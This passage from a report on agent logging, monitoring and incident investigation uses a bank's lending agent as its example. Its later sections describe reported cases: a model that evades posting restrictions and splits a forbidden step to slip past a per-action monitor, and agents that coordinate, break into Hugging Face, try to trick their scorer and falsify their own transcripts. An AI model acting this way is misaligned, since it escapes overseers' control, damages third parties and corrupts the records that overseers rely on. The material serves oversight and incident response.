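Bindschaedler and colleagues measured log entries of about half a kilobyte. An entry that also includes a tool call's inputs, result and permission might take 4 kilobytes. At that size, the lending agent's 80,000 daily events would take up 320 megabytes a day, or about 59 gigabytes over 183 days. Other material can take much more space.

| What the log keeps | Per day | In 183 days |
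|---|---|---|
| 80,000 entries of 4 kilobytes | 320 megabytes | 59 gigabytes |
| One 500-kilobyte set of documents per application | 1 gigabyte | 183 gigabytes |
| The full prompt for every call to the model | 2.2 gigabytes | 403 gigabytes |
| Only the new text in each prompt | 400 megabytes | 73 gigabytes |
| Video from one delivery robot | 108 gigabytes | 19.8 terabytes |

A prompt is all the text that the software sends to the model in one call. Agents often resend the whole conversation with each call, so prompts grow. The table is based on ten calls per application, with a first prompt of 20 kilobytes and each later prompt 20 kilobytes longer than the last. Storing only the new text saves over 80% of the space, but an investigator then has to reassemble the prompts. Storing a hash of each full prompt would let the investigator check that the reassembled version is correct.

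The robot in the table has six cameras, each producing 4 megabits a second for ten hours a day. One day of its video takes up nearly twice as much space as six months of the lending agent's entries.

Tiered storage keeps recent records in a fast, searchable system and moves older ones to a cheaper archive. If the fast system costs €0.10 per gigabyte a month and the archive €0.01, keeping 183 days of video from 100 robots in the fast system would cost about €198,000 a month. Keeping only the latest 30 days there and the rest in the archive would reduce the cost to about €49,000 a month.

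At the same prices, the bank could keep three years of entries, documents and new prompt text in the fast system for about €190 a month, so storage costs aren't a credible reason to delete its logs after six months. Retrieval from an archive may take hours, so if the bank uses one, its specification needs a separate time limit for producing the timeline of an old application.

### The conflict with data protection

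The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the use of personal data to what the purpose requires, forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than necessary, and gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances. An agent's log can easily collect too much because it can copy whatever the agent reads. A bank statement that an applicant submits as proof of income may show what medicines she buys, a donation to a political party and the name of her lodger, who is not part of the application. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, gives the example of an agent that looks through a user's contacts to send invitations. A full log of that task would contain details of people who have never used the agent. Logs can also contain passwords and other credentials.

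SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI* lists risks that the UK's data protection regulator identified in January 2026, including agents processing more personal information than they need and unintentionally using or inferring especially sensitive data. A log can provide evidence of such overreach, but if it includes everything the agent read, it also creates another copy of the sensitive data. Recording which file the agent opened, when, and under what permission is often enough to prove it overreached.

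The bank can usually refuse a request to erase log data while a law requires it to keep that data. The GDPR also makes an exception for data needed in legal claims. Once neither reason applies, the bank probably can't refuse just because its log is permanent.

A recent case about a church register supports this view. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register, and it crossed out his details but left them readable. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, thinks data can be erased even from such a register, though the church may have overriding reasons to keep it. In her view, if the church must erase the data, it has to obscure the identifying details but may keep the date and place of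 the baptism if these no longer identify him. Her opinion isn't binding and doesn't concern software, but a bank that only marks a log entry "deleted" and leaves it readable would be taking a risk.

### The UK regulator's enquiries

In October 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, confirmed it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The ICO asked several developers and their testing partners what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place at the time.

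It also opened a six-week call for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents. The call contains 30 requests, including one about tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent behaves unexpectedly. The regulator that enforces data minimisation in the UK thus also wants detailed records of agents. The document is not binding (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), but the answers will inform a statutory code. Malcolm, an ICO director, expects guidance in spring 2027.

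### How engineers can reconcile the two

When the log only refers to documents kept in a separate store, the log and the documents can have different readers and deletion dates. An investigator then needs access to both. Once a bank deletes a payslip, for example, the log shows only that the agent used it.

Redaction removes details before the recorder stores them. It should always remove passwords, because an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used but not its value. Other redactions can destroy evidence. If software blanks out every amount on a payslip, nobody can later discover that the agent read €2,400 as €3,400. Replacing a name with the same code each time, such as "employer 14", hides the name but still lets an investigator see that 30 wrongful refusals involved the same employer.

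Because backups are hard to edit, the bank can encrypt each application's data with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. When it destroys every copy of a key, all encrypted copies of that application's data become unreadable, including those in backups. The hash chain stays intact if the recorder computed the hashes from the encrypted text. However, the investigator loses everything encrypted with that key, and a manager could destroy a key to hide an unlawful refusal and cite privacy as the reason. The bank should require two people to approve each deletion, log their reason, and block deletion during a dispute.

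When the data are outside the log, the chain can hold a hash of them. An ordinary hash of a short value offers little privacy. If an applicant's monthly income is a whole number of euros up to 20,000, a thief can hash all the possible incomes in under a second and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this by adding a secret:

t = HMAC(k, m)

Here m is the data, k is a secret key for that application, HMAC is a standard way to combine them, and t is the result that goes into the chain. If the applicant later produces her payslip, an investigator with the key can check whether the agent used exactly that file. Someone without the key can't test guesses about the data, but also can't verify a genuine payslip.

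Removing names and keys may still leave someone identifiable. CEN's definition of de-identification covers indirect identification, and the exact time, amount and employer might together point to one applicant. After deletion, the bank could keep only the month, a broad range for the amount, the outcome and the model's version. The bank could then study refusal rates but not explain a particular refusal. The Council of the EU has proposed clarifying when someone remains identifiable after a code replaces their name, but the change is not yet law.

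### Who should see what

| Reader | Normal access | What the bank withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (engineers who run the agent) | Errors, times, versions and tool results, with codes instead of names | Documents and reasoning traces, except in one case at a time and for a recorded reason |
| User (a loan officer) | Actions and supporting data for the officer's own cases | Colleagues' cases |
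| Affected person (the applicant) | Her own data, who received them and the grounds for the decision | Other people's data and details of fraud checks |
| Auditor | Cases the auditor chooses, and the record of who has read the log | Names, unless a check requires them |
| Investigator | All records of the affected applications, including traces | Unrelated applications |
| Court | Entries relevant to the dispute, with proof that they are unaltered | Other applicants' entries and confidential legal advice |

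Hunton's *CIPL Publishes Report on How AI-Powered Tools Can Improve Compliance Outcomes* (2026) mentions a tension between detailed audit trails and legal privilege, the rule that keeps lawyers' advice confidential. If the bank's lawyers use an agent to discuss a disputed refusal, the bank should store that conversation separately to avoid handing it over with the loan records.

Codes and separate stores must not prevent the applicant from getting her own data. The bank needs a protected index that links her to every entry about her, or it will give an incomplete answer when she asks.

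The log is also valuable to thieves. With 2,000 applications a day, a copy of six months' logs covers 366,000 applications, and each extra month adds about 61,000. A thief could sell the payslips, use any working passwords, or study the fraud checks to design an application that passes them. The recorder can encrypt entries with a public key while the bank keeps the matching private key on another machine, so that an intruder who takes over the recorder can't read the older entries. The bank should also record every time someone reads the log and limit how much anyone can export. An investigator may need 50 applications in a day, so an attempt to copy 10,000 should raise an alarm.

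### The user's action ledger

Few users want to read 40 log entries. An action ledger is a short list, written for the user, of what an agent did. The ICO's call asks for evidence on summaries after a task and on audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. For an applicant, the lending agent's ledger might read:

- 10:02: requested your credit report from the credit bureau
- 10:02: sent your March payslip to a document-checking service
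- 10:03: decided your application without review by an employee
- 10:03: sent you a letter

Software should build each line of the user's summary from the log's fields, because an agent writing its own summary could leave out the step the user most needs to see. Routine steps can share a line, but any step that sends data to another organisation, spends money or changes a record should have its own line, with a link to correct or undo it where possible.

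Malcolm advises people to check whether an agent's permissions are for one task or ongoing, and what it remembers. A personal assistant's ledger could show both and let the user withdraw a permission or delete a memory. The ledger can't replace approval beforehand, because a user who reads that the agent has emailed all her contacts can't recall the messages. According to Legal 500, the ICO accepts that extra prompts and approval steps create friction but thinks they may be necessary.

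### Whether the log becomes surveillance

A log that covers human oversight also records what employees do. It shows when a loan officer opened a case, how long the review took and how often the officer overruled the agent. A manager could use these records to rank staff or discipline the slowest. Agents that work on someone's computer can collect far more, since they may take screenshots that include private messages. Customers face a similar risk if the bank searches its log for people to sell insurance to.

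The log also protects workers. An officer accused of approving an unlawful loan can use it to show that the agent decided alone. But a manager could still use the same record against her in another way.

Limiting what the log may be used for is a better answer. According to Legal 500, the ICO thinks an organisation can't justify reusing personal information just because its agent has found another use for it. The same reasoning should apply to a manager who finds a new use for a log. The bank can enforce the limit by storing officers' names as codes, giving managers figures only for whole teams, and revealing a name only for a specific complaint or investigation. Staff representatives could review the record of who has read the log.

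Legislation covers some of the worst uses. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that California has banned employers from using workplace surveillance tools to predict workers' emotional states, with an exception for safety technology. Another new California law requires human involvement when employers use automated systems in disciplinary or dismissal decisions. As Blank Rome describes them, neither law would stop an employer from timing how quickly an officer reviews loans.

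Critics are right that many agents could record much less about people. The bank needs to record an officer's decision, when it was made and the information on the screen, but not the officer's keystrokes or private messages. Some monitoring will remain, because the bank needs a record of officers' reviews to show that they really review the larger loans.

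## Monitoring the log and reconstructing an incident

Even an accurate, well-protected log doesn't help applicants until somebody reads it. In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue more broadly that seeing inside a system is not enough to understand or govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which apply to logs. Disclosure achieves little if the recipients have no power to act on it. Someone can also see all of a system's parts without understanding how it behaves, and what they learn about it may be wrong a few months later. Ananny and Crawford want investigators to examine the whole system, including its people and organisations, not only the software.

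This criticism is a good reason for the bank to plan how it will use the log, but it doesn't justify going without one. If refusals in one district double on Monday and nobody is responsible for checking the log, the applicants are no better off than if the bank had recorded nothing. For each kind of problem, the bank has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and what that person may stop.

### Rules, statistics and models that read the log

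The simplest monitor is a rule. The bank's software might alert an employee if the agent lends more than its limit, pays out one loan twice, or sends a refusal letter with no grounds in the log. Rules take little computation, and the employee can see at once what triggered an alert. But somebody has to anticipate each problem and write a rule for it. If an applicant wants €8,000 and the agent grants her two loans of €4,000, each is under the €5,000 limit, and a rule that checks one loan at a time raises no alert.

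An anomaly alert compares current figures with the usual ones. Suppose the agent normally refuses 30% of its 2,000 daily applications, or 600. If the applications are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of ordinary day-to-day variation, is √(2,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 20. An alert set three standard deviations above normal would go off at 662 refusals.

The same setting works badly for small groups. A district with 20 applications a day normally has six refusals, and its threshold is just over 12, so refusals could double without an alert. Over a week, the district normally has 42 refusals and the threshold is about 58, so a doubling to 84 would trigger an alert. Anomaly alerts also miss faults that were there from the start, because the software treats the faulty figures as normal.

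A language model can check whether an agent's actions fit its task, which lets it catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, though a reasoning trace may omit what drove a decision. The monitor also reads text from outside the bank. In their study of OpenClaw, Li and colleagues warn that an attacker's content can distort an agent's logs and make them harder to audit. A forged payslip might state that the application has already passed review, so the bank should test its monitor with such documents.

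### How many alerts the lending agent produces

At an error rate of 0.1%, 80 of the lending agent's 80,000 daily events contain an error. If a monitor catches three-quarters of these errors and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 79,920 error-free events (its false-alarm rate), it produces 60 correct alerts and about 400 false ones a day.

The table compares this setting with two others, using invented rates and five minutes of an employee's time for each alert.

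| Setting | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct | Time to review all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2% | 72 of 80 | 1,598 | 4% | 139 hours |
| Middle | 0.5% | 60 of 80 | 400 | 13% | 38 hours |
| Strict | 0.05% | 40 of 80 | 40 | 50% | 7 hours |

The bank would need almost five full-time employees to review the alerts from the middle setting. A reviewer who has dismissed 50 false alerts in a row may dismiss the next one without reading it. The strict setting needs only one employee but misses half the errors.

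A second check can improve on both. Suppose another model reads the 460 alerts from the middle setting, discards 90% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the correct ones. That leaves 94 alerts, 54 of them correct, which one employee can review in just under eight hours. For about the same work as the strict setting, the bank catches 54 errors instead of 40. This assumes the second model can recognise the first one's mistakes, but two copies of the same model would probably make many of the same ones.

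The bank should also ask suppliers whether the false-alarm rates they quote are per event or per application. A rate of 0.5% means 400 false alerts a day if it is per event, but only about ten if it is per application.

### Monitoring whole runs

The two loans of €4,000 show why a monitor needs to look at more than one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with an internal model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI told the model to post the results of an experiment only on the company's chat service, but the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then published the results on GitHub. In another case, the model got past a check on individual actions by dividing a forbidden step into parts that looked harmless.

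OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is evading a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

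OpenAI published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much work the monitor would create or how much it would miss. The severity ratings are also open to question. In one miss rated low-severity, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

Since its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI has extended monitoring of reasoning and actions to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. According to figures OpenAI gave in August 2026, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the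 activity.

The rule about pausing is valuable because it lets people know in advance what to do when they are unsure. The bank could adopt it, but could not pause the whole lending agent at every alert, because 94 half-hour pauses a day would add up to 47 hours. An alert should normally hold up only the application concerned. An employee on call could stop the whole agent if, for example, ten alerts within an hour had the same cause.

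### Reconstructing a double payment

Suppose a borrower reports that the bank has paid out her €4,000 loan twice. The bank's investigator first freezes the record by suspending deletion, copying the log with its latest checkpoint, and saving the agent's memory, instructions, tools and model version before anyone repairs anything. An engineer who restarts the agent too early may restore payments but lose the agent's working memory.

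The investigator then aligns the clocks, because the agent's server and the payment gateway may disagree about the time by several seconds. The difference can be estimated from any exchange of messages that both systems logged:

offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

The agent sends a request at t1 and receives the reply at t4, according to its own clock. The gateway receives the request at t2 and sends the reply at t3, according to the gateway's clock. Suppose these times, in seconds after 10:02, are t1 = 0, t2 = 7.3, t3 = 7.5 and t4 = 0.8. The estimated offset is ((t2 - t1) + (t3 - t4)) / 2 = (7.3 + 6.7) / 2 = 7, so the gateway's clock is about seven seconds ahead. The two messages spent 0.6 seconds in transit altogether, so the estimate is wrong by 0.3 seconds at most.

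With that correction, the investigator can put both systems' entries into one timeline.

| Agent's clock | Gateway's clock | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:00 | 10:14:07 | The agent requests a payment of €4,000 |
| 10:14:09 | 10:14:16 | The gateway makes the payment, but its confirmation gets lost |
| 10:14:10 | 10:14:17 | The agent stops waiting for a reply |
| 10:14:11 | 10:14:18 | The agent requests the payment again |
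| 10:14:12 | 10:14:19 | The gateway pays a second time, and the agent receives a confirmation |

Without the correction, the gateway's first payment, recorded at 10:14:16, would seem to come five seconds after the agent's second request, at 10:14:11. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the agent could not have detected the payment before sending that request. The payment had actually gone out two seconds before the request, and a query to the gateway would have shown it.

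Next, the investigator checks the timeline against records the bank does not control. The borrower's account statement lists two deposits, which confirms that the gateway paid twice rather than logging one payment twice.

The investigator then looks for the earliest point at which a different action would have changed the outcome. The agent would have paid only once if it had queried the gateway at 10:14:11. The programmers who designed the payment tool could have prevented the second payment earlier, by having the first request carry a reference number that the gateway could use to reject repeats. The investigator can't tell from the timeline whether the mistake was the agent's or the programmers', because that depends on what the bank expected of each.

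Finally, the investigator tests the explanation by rerunning the application in a trial environment. When a simulated gateway loses its first confirmation, the agent pays twice in 31 of 50 runs. It never pays twice in 50 runs when the confirmation arrives, nor when the confirmation is lost but the request carries a reference number. These results support the explanation and the repair, although zero in 50 is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

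### Why a replay may not repeat the run

In 19 of the first 50 replays, the agent did not make the mistake it had made with the real borrower. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one partly at random. The results can vary even with that randomness turned off, because computers round numbers as they add them. The order of the additions therefore affects the last digits, and that order may depend on what else the server is processing. A tiny difference can change one word, which can lead to a different tool call. The agent is less likely to repeat a long run exactly than a short one.

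The surroundings also change, for example when another agent responds differently. OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the test of the new safeguards, because of randomness and because OpenAI could not perfectly recreate the environment. This makes the test harder to interpret, since a monitor has nothing to catch when the model behaves well.

An investigator can reduce these problems by giving the model its saved history up to a chosen step and letting it run freely only from there. This tests one step while keeping everything before it the same. The method is harder to use when the agent does something new, such as sending the credit bureau a query it did not send the first time, because the log contains no response to it. A simulated bureau can supply one, but the result then depends partly on the simulation.

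### Finding the responsible step automatically

The bank can't investigate all of its 78 or so faulty applications a day in such detail, so it would like software to find the cause. Researchers call this failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues presented Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The paper defines the decisive step much as the investigator of the double payment would, as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

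The study tested three ways for a language model to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and only 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step.

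Later methods improved on this. West, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, had a model propose a cause, suggest a correction and predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The method found the right step in 47.5% of the benchmark's failures from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built ones. *TRAIL* (2025), by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, sets a harder task. Models must find every error in 148 recorded runs and name its type and location. The best model they tested scored 11%.

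A method that is right less than half the time can only suggest where an investigator should look first. Newer models would probably do better, but investigators who used a much newer one in the summer of 2026 still found it unreliable for this kind of work. The Who&When labels also allow only one decisive step per failure, whereas the double payment had two defensible candidates.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

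In July 2026 investigators had to reconstruct the actions of more than a thousand agents at once. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work in isolation. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible.

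According to OpenAI, agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. They gained access to the internet, found exposed credentials there, and used them to enter Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of its production systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

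OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the messages at the time. Staff had seen the message board but did not understand what it meant, which is the gap that Ananny and Crawford describe. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the alert of 27 June also reached people, so the new rule about pausing when in doubt may help more than paging the team earlier.

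The two companies needed outside records to connect their investigations. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and did not at first seem related. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's software service and the same storage account.

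### What the investigators used and established

Hugging Face's forensics team reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from the company's own logs. OpenAI had its security alerts, the preserved storage and the records of its training and evaluation runs. It also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate independently. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and METR and Redwood's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

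METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on two sets of records. One is a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Many entries were fragments of larger files. The investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with a few thousand more probably left unsorted. The other set is about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning trace.

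METR and Redwood concluded from these that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. To find out how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

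Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, mentions that the agents also sought specific solutions, so the accounts are partly compatible. METR and Redwood's account is better supported here because they traced the motive through the agents' messages as well as their reasoning. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did in its systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's post-mortem, thought the agent was somewhat cautiously exploring what it could do, not trying to break things.

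### What remained uncertain

The agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts, wrongly believing that the scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. METR and Redwood found at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, in which the recorded result of a tool call was false because an agent had interfered with it. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones, which might leave no trace in a transcript.

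OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless the monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, and neither report resolves the apparent conflict.

A similar doubt applies to the message board. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR considers tampering unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it and none of the attempts it saw had succeeded. An earlier copy would have removed much of the doubt. Some agents also communicated by other routes, and nobody could explain why a large share of them stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

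The investigators could not read all the material, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using an estimated $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of those pages. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

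The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described the submission of malicious code under a misleading label without making clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Even so, humans alone could not have investigated so much material in the time they had.

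After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant the investigators also could not do the last step of a reconstruction, which is to test their explanations by replaying the model.

### What access the outsiders had

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196, some of which they already had. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

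OpenAI agreed on seven questions with the investigators and set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the free credits, but it admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some editorial decisions.

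A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to control what they publish and to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents. If companies refuse, the commenter suggested, the law should require it for sufficiently serious incidents. METR and Redwood, however, consider the arrangement an excellent precedent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the work.

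The investigators had enough access to study what the agents did, and their access improved when they asked for more. The commenter's objection is much stronger when applied to the conduct of OpenAI's staff. The seven questions did not include whether staff should have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of that decision.

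## Reporting incidents to authorities and the public

An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that a system has caused or nearly caused harm. It lets outsiders ask questions that the company has not asked itself, and it warns others who use the same software. If one bank's payslip reader has a fault, the same fault probably affects other banks that bought that reader.

### The parts of a reporting process

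The bank first needs a definition of a reportable event that its staff can apply to individual cases. "The same fault has led to the refusal of ten or more applicants" is specific enough, whereas "serious harm" is too vague. The bank can set its internal threshold lower than the legal one. It then has to find events that may meet the definition, using automated monitors, complaints, and loan officers' overrides.

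Software should record the time when a detector flags an event, so that nobody can later choose a more convenient start for the reporting period. A named employee, with a deputy to cover holidays, should decide whether to report. That employee should not need permission from the team that runs the agent, and should write down the reasons for any decision not to report. Bengio and colleagues also call for organisations to have clear internal processes for escalating concerns and reporting incidents.

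Software can fill in much of the report from the log, including times, versions and the number of people affected. The employee explains what the figures mean. The bank corrects the report as it learns more and keeps the earlier versions so that the authority can see what changed.

The quality of an incident report depends on the logs behind it. In February 2026 a fault caused OpenAI to lose some of its customers' audit-log entries. According to OpenAI's account of the root cause (2026), its cloud supplier had no detailed change records from which to restore them, so only some of the data could be recovered. A company that has to report an incident from a period with lost log entries should state which entries are missing.

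### Five reporting duties compared

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The table compares the European and American duties with an older vehicle-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

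| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, which informs the Commission | Article 73 requires no publication |
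| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model's weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office | The code requires no publication of the reports |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in 24-hour cases | A yearly anonymised summary |
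| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents involving those models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | The state, with a new oversight office in its financial services department | Yearly reports from that office |
| NHTSA crash order, third amendment (June 2025) | Named makers and operators of automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems | A crash with the system in use up to 30 seconds before impact, if it meets set criteria for harm | 5 days for the more serious crashes; monthly for lesser crashes of automated vehicles | NHTSA | Data on individual crashes, with some fields redacted |

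The details of Article 73 come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the deadlines in the code come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. CounselStack reproduces the reporting section of SB 53, and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises its definitions. The New York deadline is the one Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the law in December 2025.

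Article 73, SB 53 and the EU code all allow for incomplete knowledge of an incident. Article 73 accepts an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, and SB 53 lets developers file amendments. The code calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offers providers a form for reports under Article 73.

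The thresholds matter more than the deadlines, because an event below the threshold has no deadline. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California considered the Hugging Face break-in too minor to report under this law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same break-in was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be.

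Developers also talk to regulators outside the formal process. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission about their agents' break-ins before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about a later security incident, known as RubyGems, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. A briefing may reach the regulator sooner than a formal report, but it leaves no standard record to compare with later incidents.

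### When the clock starts

The deadlines in the AI laws depend on what the company knows. Under Article 73, the 15 days start when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, "becomes aware" of the incident, but the article does not define awareness. Under SB 53 the period starts at discovery, and under New York's law it starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If staff see suspicious activity on 1 March and spend three weeks deciding what it was, New York's 72 hours might not begin until 22 March.

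NHTSA's order leaves companies less room for delay. The reporting deadline starts when a company has notice of a crash, meaning it has received facts or allegations that would meet the criteria, even if it has not verified them. These can come from any source, including a newspaper article.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also rewards companies for not looking for incidents. Suppose two developers each have 12 undetected incidents in their records. One reviews all its runs, finds the 12 and has to report them. The other doesn't review its runs, so it has nothing to report and its public record looks better.

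One remedy is to require companies to monitor their systems. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to do so after sale. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information.

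Lawmakers could also treat a company as aware of an incident once its log contains evidence that a reasonable check would have found. That would remove the incentive to leave the log unread, but a company could then protect itself by recording less, so the rule would work only alongside a duty to keep adequate logs.

### A timeline for a fault in the lending agent

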